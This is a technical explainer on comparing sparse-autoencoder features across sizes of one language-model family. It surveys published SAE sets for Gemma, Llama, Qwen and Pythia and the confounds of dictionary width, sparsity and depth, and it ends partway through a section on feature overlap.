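# Do larger language models have more abstract features? Comparing sparse autoencoders across sizes of one model family

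## What does a sparse autoencoder show, and what would make one of its features more abstract?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It converts that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, into a short list of active "features" from a dictionary that may hold millions. Many features have a meaning that a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, text in Hebrew letters or a bug in a computer program. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs.

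Research groups have published SAEs for language models of several sizes, so we can compare the features of large and small models. For example, when both process the sentence "the dog barked", does the large model use a feature closer to the general idea of a dog, while the small model uses one closer to the English word?

### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The layer's attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP block, which consists of neurons, processes each token separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream.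 *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, since a single block usually contributes only a small fraction of the total. The numbers in the vector at a given layer are the model's activations there.

Examining these numbers one at a time to find what each responds to usually doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The problem is worse in the residual stream, where the individual numbers have no special status. Applying any reversible linear transformation to the vectors, then undoing it in the weights that follow,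 would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the residual stream and concludes that there is no reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single number in the vector.

They explain the mixing as superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. To show that this can happen, they trained a tiny network to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more concepts,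 because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why rarity matters with an even smaller case. Two concepts, each present with probability *p*, share a single number, which goes up by 1 when the first is present and down by 1 when the second is. A positive value is read as the first concept being present, and a negative value as the second. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability *p*². If each concept appears once in a hundred tokens, that is one token in ten thousand, and the reading recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. A purely linear reading never recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are, so separating concepts in superposition takes a nonlinear step.

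A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts at right angles in two dimensions, then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron responds to both concepts, but the concepts do not overlap, and rotating them back separates them perfectly.

### How an SAE works

An SAE looks for the directions. Write **x** for the activation vector, of length *n*. The SAE has *M* features, and *M*, its dictionary width, is normally many times larger than *n* (the ratio is the expansion factor). An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

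$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction in the model's activation space. The vectors **b** are constant offsets. The function σ determines which features are active. In the SAEs that matter most for comparing model sizes, σ is the JumpReLU, which leaves a raw score *z* unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. Each feature has its own learned threshold.

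Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is λ times the number of active features. The average of that number over many tokens is the SAE's L0.

In a made-up example, the activation is (2.0, 1.9, 2.3) and the autoencoder has four features. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero, and every threshold is 0.5.

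| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.32 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.00 times the first direction to 2.98 times the second and gets (2.00, 1.79, 2.38), close to the original. The squared error is about 0.02. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for two active features is also 0.02, so the loss is about 0.04. Without the threshold, all four features would be active. The two weak ones would pull the rebuilt vector away from the original, raising the error to about 0.10, and the penalty would double. If feature 1 stands for dogs and feature 2 for questions, the SAE has turned three numbers with no obvious meaning into "dogs, strength 2; questions, strength 3".

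Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative scores, and an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features rather than their number. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that a feature that should be off often has a small positive score, which a ReLU keeps. Lowering all the scores removes these false positives but also makes the SAE underestimate the features that should be on, and the L1 penalty has a similar shrinking effect. A threshold determines whether a feature is on without changing the estimate of its strength. However, the number of active features changes only in whole steps, so ordinary training has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by using the scores close to a threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, their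 SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully at equal sparsity than one rival design and at least as faithfully as another.

A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, which researchers report as a higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The number of features active on a token therefore depends on a setting that people choose as well as on the model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice explicit by using a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target number of active features.

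### What a feature is evidence of

A sparse autoencoder does not label its features. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They can also give those texts to a language model and ask it for a label, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes. To compute the automated interpretability score, a language model is given only the written description and predicts where the feature will be active on texts it has not seen. The score measures how accurate the predictions are.

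Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from weakest to strongest, starting with "some decoder can extract this information from the activations" and ending with "this feature explains the network's computation". A label that predicts activations well does not establish the strongest claim, since the network might never use the feature. They also cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This casts doubt on comparing two models by such scores.

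Interventions give stronger evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they increased the activation of a feature for code errors, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. As another control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model and fitted an SAE to the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, which suggests that the trained model's richer features reflect what it learned and not only patterns in the text.

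A missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. A model can also express a concept through a combination of broader features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York State".

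### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of impressive features often mention abstraction, sharing across languages and monosemanticity together, but any one of these properties can change without the others changing.

An abstract feature responds to the same meaning across different wordings, languages or scripts. A language-agnostic feature, which is active on the same content in several languages, is one testable case of abstraction, because a text and its translation differ in almost everything except meaning. A monosemantic feature responds to one identifiable concept and to nothing unrelated.

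A feature can be monosemantic without being abstract. One that is active only on the French word *chien* is fully monosemantic, but it stays off for *dog*, *perro* and even *toutou*, a French child's word for a dog. A feature that is active for dogs in every language and also for tax forms is abstract in its response to dogs, but polysemantic. A feature can also be abstract within English without being shared between languages, for example if it responds to "doctor", "physician" and "the woman who treated him" but to nothing in French.

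Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature therefore had a single meaning, which was about the writing system. It was active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, whatever the text was about. A count of the features shared by an Arabic text and a Farsi text would include it, but it would not be evidence that the texts share a meaning. The same is true of a feature that responds to full stops. A study of translations therefore needs an unrelated-text baseline, which is the overlap between texts that do not mean the same thing.

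It is also hard to judge whether a broad feature is monosemantic. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Templeton and colleagues labelled it "transit infrastructure", which treats these as one concept, though a stricter judge might see several. The feature also responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Whether it counts as monosemantic therefore depends on the label and on whether weak activations are included. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem monosemantic when people inspect only the strongest examples, so they sampled the whole range of activation strengths.

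Monosemanticity and abstraction also need different tests. Monosemanticity is mainly a matter of specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Abstraction also requires sensitivity, which is whether the feature activates when the concept appears in a new form. Templeton and colleagues scored specificity by having a language model grade activating texts from 0 to 3. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, which is harder to get for more abstract features.

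### Where the question came from

The idea that size might matter goes back to these two Anthropic reports, whose models are far behind current ones. In the 2023 report, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the MLP block of a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of them scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron got 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, and the median feature got 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Many of the features they found tracked the surface of the text, such as Hebrew letters, DNA sequences and base64 strings (a way of encoding data as text). A larger dictionary had more than a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose.

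In the 2024 report, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of at most 35%). The report describes the features as "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal", where multimodal means that they respond to images as well as text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language shown, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. The code-error feature responded to division by zero, invalid inputs, and a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

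Templeton and colleagues wrote that the one-layer model's features "reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world", and they expected more depth from a much larger model. That impression is reasonable, but the two studies were not a controlled comparison of model sizes. Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size. The 2023 SAEs were trained on MLP activations and the 2024 ones on the residual stream, at a layer the team picked because it expected abstract features there. Even the narrowest Sonnet dictionary was eight times as wide as the widest one for the small model, and width alone changes what features look like. Through feature splitting, one "San Francisco" feature in the narrowest Sonnet dictionary became eleven in the widest. The 2024 team also looked for sophisticated features, and nobody ran the multilingual test on the one-layer model. Even in Sonnet, the evidence for generality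 was patchy. Features for Python syntax carried over to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to the more distant Haskell, and the code-error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of a feature spanning many programming languages.

A cleaner test is to take several models from one family, which differ mainly in size, fit SAEs to them in the same way, and measure whether abstraction, sharing across languages and monosemanticity each increase with size. Theory does not settle the answer. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On that definition, larger models should be less crowded, and features with a single meaning should be easier to find in them. But larger models also learn more concepts, so the crowding may persist. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer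 model partly because they thought it would have fewer "true features" to find. Larger models could even share less across languages, if they had separate features for *chien* and *dog* where a small model had room only for a common one.

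## Which open sparse autoencoders cover several sizes of one model family?

Training SAEs for several sizes of a large model takes so much computing power and storage that people who want to compare sizes usually start from published SAEs. For Gemma Scope, the first large open set, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. Published sets are more useful for comparing sizes when the SAEs for different sizes match closely in width, L0, training text and relative depth (a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total number of layers), and Google's two sets match best.

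### Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, a family of open Google models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B), which are the numbers a model learns in training. It has SAEs at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. For the 27B model, it has residual-stream SAEs at just three layers.

The 2B and 9B models are the better pair to compare. Both have a 16k dictionary (16,384 features) at every layer. Every layer also has a second, wider dictionary, but its width is 65k in the 2B model and 131k in the 9B model. Near the middle of each model, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of six widths from 16k to 524k, each twice the last, so that others could study feature splitting. Three layers in each model also have a dictionary of about a million features (1m).

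The 2B, 9B and 27B models can all be compared at equal SAE width and relative depth at only one point, with 131k-wide SAEs halfway through each model. The 27B model has SAEs only at that width, and the 2B model has that width only at layer 12. Layers count from zero, so layer 12 of 26 in the 2B model, layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model and layer 22 of 46 in the 27B model are each exactly halfway. The 9B and 27B models can also be compared about a quarter and three quarters of the way through. SAEs of equal width were trained on equal amounts of text (4 billion tokens for 16k, 16 billion for 1m and 8 billion for the other widths).

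L0 is harder to match. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE with several values of the sparsity setting λ and published whatever L0 resulted. In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the 2B residual stream, the 65k SAEs at layer 12 have average L0s of 21, 38, 72, 141 and 297. The 1m SAEs at the same layer range from 19 to 207, and the 16k SAEs at layer 2 range from 13 to 304. Researchers who want equal L0 across two models therefore have to choose the closest pair, and the labelled L0s are only approximate on other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured average L0s of 38.3 and 76.1 on the WikiText dataset for two 2B SAEs labelled 36 and 70.

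The SAEs' training text also makes them less useful for studying languages other than English. Lieberum and colleagues drew it from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the earlier Gemma 1 models, which was mostly English. Among the kinds of text they tested, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and the team suspects the English training text is the reason. An SAE trained on little French may lack features for French concepts that the model represents.

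### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It had earlier given fundamental SAE research a lower priority because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported, SAEs did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts.

The set covers Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer users. Every layer of all ten models has SAEs on the same three sites as before, with widths of 16k and 262k and a target L0 of 10 or 100.

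Four layers per model have a wider choice. For the residual stream, McDougall and colleagues trained four widths there (16k, 65k, 262k and 1m), each with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150, which makes twelve SAEs per layer. The 1m width exists only for the residual stream. The team chose the layers by relative depth:

| Gemma 3 model | Layers in the model | 25% depth | 50% depth | 65% depth | 85% depth |
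|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1B | 26 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 4B | 34 | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 12B | 48 | 12 | 24 | 31 | 41 |
| 27B | 62 | 16 | 31 | 40 | 53 |

This grid has the same twelve combinations at every model size, so a researcher can hold width, target L0 and approximate depth fixed and change only the model. Repeating the comparison at another width or L0 shows whether the result holds. The range of widths also helps because a given width gives a smaller expansion factor on a larger model, which has a longer activation vector. It may therefore be fairer to compare a narrow dictionary on a small model with a wider one on a large model.

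McDougall and colleagues also used the same training recipe for all runs, with one learning rate and one batch size. They rescaled the activations to a standard size before training so that the same settings would work across layers. Their penalty steers each SAE toward a target L0, which removes most of the searching for pairs with similar L0 that Gemma Scope requires, though some checking is still necessary. The user instructions group the SAEs into L0 bands, such as 30–60 for "medium", and a configuration file gives the exact figure.

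At the four chosen layers, the release also includes SAEs trained from different random starting points (seeds), for one combination of width and L0. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if their seeds differ, and these extra SAEs show how large that difference is. For example, if 30% of the features in a 4B dictionary have no counterpart in a 12B dictionary, but 25% also have none in a second 4B dictionary, model size explains little of the mismatch.

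The depths in the column headings are approximate. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 5 of the 270M model is the sixth of 18, or 33% of the way through, while layer 16 of the 27B model is the 17th of 62, or 27%. The gap is smaller in later layers. At the nominal 85% depth, the 270M model is at 89% and the 27B model is at 87%. If features become more abstract with depth, the comparison slightly favors the small model at the earliest of the four depths.

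McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models by continuing to train the finished base-model SAEs on conversations, using prompts from two public datasets and Gemma's own replies. This makes it easier to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Comparing sizes is simplest using either the base or the instruction-tuned models throughout.

It is unwise to attribute differences between a Gemma 2 model and a Gemma 3 model to size, because their SAEs were trained differently. The Gemma 3 SAEs were trained with an extra penalty on features that are active very often, which left none that responded to more than 10% of tokens. Gemma Scope, the Gemma 2 release, has a cluster of such features. The Gemma 3 SAEs also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on its own. This encourages the SAE to keep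 broad features there even when the dictionary is wide. McDougall and colleagues list whether this solves feature splitting as an open question.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders for every layer of every model size. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it approximates what an MLP block computes instead of reconstructing an activation. Cross-layer transcoders, which do this for the whole model at once, are available only for the 270M and 1B models. The original Gemma Scope has transcoders only for the 2B model.

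### Llama

Meta's Llama models are as widely used as Gemma in this kind of research, but nobody has published a matching set of SAEs for them. The most complete set, Llama Scope (2024), has 256 SAEs covering every layer of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They are variants of the TopK design, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero, whereas a JumpReLU SAE can have more active features on some tokens than on others.

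In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced one SAE for each model, building on earlier work in which the company trained on a million chatbot conversations. Goodfire does not give the widths there, but the feature browser Neuronpedia has a page for feature number 65,279 of the 70B model, so that SAE has at least 65,280 features. For Llama 3.2 1B, there are Aquinlabs' *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* and EleutherAI's *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*, which has no documentation beyond its name.

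| SAEs | Model | Layers | Width | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 3.1 8B, base | all | 32k and 128k | TopK variant |
| Goodfire | 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 19 | not given | 91 on average |
| Goodfire | 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 50 | at least 65,280 | 121 on average |
| Aquinlabs | 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | all 16 | 32,768 | exactly 32 |
| EleutherAI | 3.2 1B | not given | 131k, by its name | not given |

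The two Goodfire SAEs are the closest to a matched pair. Both models are instruction-tuned, and the chosen layers are about 60% of the way through each. But the larger model's SAE has a third more features active per token (a higher L0), and there is only one SAE per model, so no closer match is available. If the 70B model shared more features between a text and its translation, the higher L0 alone might explain this. The models also belong to different Llama releases.

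For the 1B and 8B models, the Aquinlabs SAEs and the narrower Llama Scope SAEs have the same width and both use a form of TopK, but the Aquinlabs SAEs were trained on an instruction-tuned model and the Llama Scope SAEs on a base model. It is unclear how much this difference matters. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, measured by how much the model's predictions worsened when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. The base SAEs looked weaker when measured by FVU.

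### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models now have the widest choice of SAEs after Gemma. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven models across the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 generations. All are TopK SAEs trained on Alibaba's own pretraining data.

| Model | Length of activation vector | Width | Active features per token | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
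| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 32k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 64k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,048 | 32k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4,096 | 64k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5,120 | 80k | 50 or 100 | instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32k or 128k | 50 (32k) or 100 (128k) | base |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32k or 128k | 50 (32k) or 100 (128k) | base |

*Qwen-Scope* matches the number of active features exactly across model sizes, while Gemma Scope 2 does so only approximately. The first five Qwen-Scope models all use an expansion factor of 16, so a larger model in this group nearly always has a wider dictionary, and its features may look more specific for that reason alone. Google instead kept the dictionary widths fixed.

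Each generation has only two base models in this group, too few to establish a trend. Qwen3.5 27B would be a third for its generation, but its SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned version.

The last two models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Their activation vectors are only as long as those of the smallest Qwen models. Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B therefore have SAEs with the same width, expansion factor and L0, which isn't possible for any two sizes in Gemma Scope 2. But the two models differ in architecture as well as size.

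Before training, Deng and colleagues also removed activations of extreme magnitude, which appeared most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token of a text. They did not publish the exact cutoff, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out, so other researchers cannot reproduce the filter precisely.

Another Alibaba group, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), used a recipe closer to Google's in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, using a public collection of educational web pages. The 1.7B and 4B models have SAEs at every layer, on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs. The 8B model has them only on the residual stream of its first nine of 36 layers, so these SAEs can't be used to compare the middle layers of all three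 models, where Templeton and colleagues had expected to find abstract features. In June 2026 the group said it would release the weights in the following months.

Some researchers combine SAEs from different model families. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied how models settle on an output language, using Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 4B, *Qwen-Scope* for Qwen3.5 9B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. This is a sensible way to check whether a finding holds beyond one family, but it cannot isolate the effect of size because the models and SAEs differ in too many other ways.

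### Pythia

Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, seems well suited to this comparison because all its sizes were trained on the same public text, but its published SAEs are less useful. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists EleutherAI's SAEs for the 70M and 160M models, all TopK with 32k features and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The 70M SAEs keep 16 features per token and the 160M ones keep 32, so the larger model's SAEs have twice the L0. The paper also lists another researcher's SAEs for a variant of the 70M model, but these use a plain ReLU and were trained on about a quarter as much text.

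*Group-SAE* (2024) shows what a matched set of Pythia SAEs could look like. It trained SAEs on the 160M, 410M and 1B models with the same expansion factor (16), the same number of active features (128) and the same billion tokens of text. Layers are still awkward to match across sizes, because the 410M model has 24 layers while the 1B model has only 16, each working on a vector twice as long.

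## What must be held fixed for a fair comparison between sizes?

Any measurement of SAE features depends on both the model and its autoencoder. If Gemma 3 27B scores higher than Gemma 3 1B on some measure of abstraction, the cause could be model size, but it could also be a difference in dictionary width, L0, layer, the share of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, its training text or its random initialization. Researchers can control some of these factors by choosing suitable SAEs from a published set. Others are linked, so fixing one changes another.

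### Two ways to match width

Dictionaries for two models can have either the same number of features, as in Gemma Scope 2, or the same expansion factor, as for most of the models in *Qwen-Scope*. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions in the model's activation vectors, so the two comparisons differ more when that number of dimensions varies more between the models.

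*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives vector lengths of 1,152 for the 1B Gemma 3 model and 5,376 for the 27B model. Configuration files on Hugging Face list 640 for the 270M model and 2,560 for the 4B model. For the 12B model, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,012 million parameters in the table that converts tokens to vectors, and dividing by a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives a length of 3,860. The same calculation gives lengths half a percent too high for the 4B and 27B models, so the true length for the 12B model is about 3,840.

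Dividing each dictionary width by these lengths gives the expansion factors of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs:

| Gemma 3 model | Activation length | 16k | 65k | 262k | 1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 26 | 102 | 410 | 1,638 |
| 1B | 1,152 | 14 | 57 | 228 | 910 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 26 | 102 | 410 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 4.3 | 17 | 68 | 273 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 12 | 49 | 195 |

When the dictionaries have equal width, the smallest model's is 8.4 times as large as the biggest model's, relative to the activation vector it reconstructs. The difference is only twofold for the Gemma 2 models. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) lists activation vectors ranging from 2,304 dimensions for the 2B model to 4,608 for the 27B model.

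Dictionary width matters if larger models have more to represent, and there is evidence that they do. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 features active per token, the larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened. So a 16k dictionary probably covers less of a large model than of a small one. The result does not show how much wider the dictionary should be, and widening it in proportion to the activation length is only a guess.

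A made-up case shows how equal width could mislead. Suppose a small and a large model both represent the general idea of a dog, the English word *dog* and the French word *chien*. The small model's SAE learns a feature for each. The large model represents many more concepts, so its SAE, which also has 16,384 features, learns only the general dog feature. On "the dog barked" and its French translation, the small model's SAE has two dog features active per sentence, and the sentences share only the general one. In the large model's SAE, the general feature is the only dog feature active on either sentence. The large model therefore looks completely language-agnostic and the small one only partly so, although they represent dogs identically.

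Matching the expansion factor creates the opposite problem. The average feature is active on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the width. At an L0 of 50, that is 0.3% of tokens for a 16k dictionary, whatever the size of the model. To match the expansion factor of the 270M model's dictionary, the 27B model would need a dictionary 8.4 times as wide, and at the same L0 its average feature would be active 8.4 times less often. Rarer features tend to be more specific, so the large model would look less abstract. Neither way of matching is neutral, so it makes sense to report both.

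*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) shows how varying model size and dictionary size separately can change a conclusion. It tested SAEs that score features by the angle between vectors instead of the usual dot product, and measured how much this improved the best single feature's ability to identify a known property of a text. An earlier reading of the results had credited the gains to larger dictionaries. The paper then trained SAEs on Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B at expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16, with three random seeds per combination. Averaged over model sizes, the gains at the three expansion factors were 9.4%, 8.9% and 7.9%, a difference within the noise between seeds. Averaged over expansion factors, they were 5.3% for the 1.7B model, 11.7% for 4B and 9.2% for 8B. The gains therefore varied with model size rather than dictionary size, though they did not rise steadily as models grew.

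### What a wider dictionary does to the features

Feature splitting, in which one "San Francisco" feature becomes eleven, is the best-known effect of width, but there are others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a method they called stitching, which moves features one at a time from a wide SAE into a narrower one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the narrow SAE had missed. If it got worse, that information was now represented twice, so the researchers replaced the old features it resembled with the new one. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched any direction in the narrow dictionary.

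The experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The wider SAEs contained finer versions of existing features, completely new features, and combinations of features. For example, if a model represents three colors and three shapes separately, a narrow SAE can have six features, one for each color and shape. A wider SAE may have nine, one for each pairing, because representing a blue square with one feature is sparser than using separate features for "blue" and "square". One GPT-2 feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

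Features that combine concepts are a particular problem for research on languages. A wide dictionary could contain a feature for dogs in French text, which would look language-specific even if the model represents "dog" and "French" separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct width and suggest trying several.

Narrow dictionaries mix concepts in a different way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with just one feature on artificial data containing two concepts. The first was present a quarter of the time, and the second appeared only alongside the first, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally the SAE would have learned only the first concept, but it learned a blend whose alignment with the second was about a quarter as strong as its alignment with the first. This happens because squared error is lower when the SAE rebuilds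 both correlated concepts imperfectly than when it rebuilds one perfectly and misses the other.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unaltered copy. If the old features had been blends, they should shift once the new features represented part of what was blended. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below and fell as the width increased, but it was still present at 65,536. Since hedging comes from having fewer features than the model has concepts, a 16k dictionary should show more hedging on a 27B model than on a 270M one. This is another way equal width could make large models' features look broad, though it is an inference, because most of these measurements come from a single model.

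Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that have their own specific feature. For example, a feature for US cities might be active on every city except New York and Detroit. Matryoshka training, which Google used for Gemma Scope 2, reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that it increases hedging. The first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations without the rest, so it acts like a very narrow SAE. That part also holds the general features that matter most in a study of abstraction.

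*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) reports more encouraging results about stability. The paper assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. It proves that, under certain conditions, wider SAEs should then recover more of these features, starting with the most common in the training text. The theory was tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4k SAEs had a match at every larger width. Some broad features split and disappeared at intermediate widths, then reappeared in the widest SAEs alongside their narrower versions.

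If this carries over to the residual stream of ordinary language models, which Peng and colleagues did not test, most of the common features in a narrow dictionary do not depend on its width. However, a 16k dictionary would then contain only the most common features of any model. If a 27B model differs from smaller ones by having many rare concepts, a comparison at 16k would miss them.

Width can also affect automated interpretability scores, but results are mixed. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied embeddings of scientific abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* and found higher scores for narrower SAEs with fewer active features, probably because coarse features are easier to label. Gao and colleagues, who used short token patterns as explanations, found that features were easiest to explain in wider SAEs with fewer active features. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall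 and colleagues found that neither width nor L0 had a significant effect on the scores. A difference in scores between model sizes at a single width is therefore weak evidence about the models.

### L0 and the overlap between two texts

Studies of sharing between languages usually compare the sets of features active on two texts. If *A* and *B* are those sets, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

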